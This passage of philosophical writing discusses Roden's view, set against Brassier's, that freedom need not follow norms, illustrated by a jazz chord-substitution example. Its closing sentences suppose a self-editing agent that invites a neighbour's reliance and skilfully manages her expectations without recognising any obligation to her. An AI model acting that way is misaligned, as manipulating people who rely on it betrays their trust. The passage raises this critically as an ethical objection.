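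Roden, in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, doubts that freedom requires norms. He is replying to Ray Brassier, who holds that being free means following rules that one can also represent and change. Roden's counterexample is jazz. The notes B and F belong to the chord G7, which listeners expect to lead to C, but they also belong to D-flat 7, so a player can use them to move into an unrelated key. Roden thinks that musicians learn such expectations as recipes, and that their freedom lies in responding fluently to events they can't fully control. A self-editing agent might well be free in this sense. But the agent invited its neighbour to rely on it, whereas a pianist who surprises the audience hasn't betrayed anyone, and the agent could become very skilled at managing its neighbour's expectations without seeing that it owed her anything.
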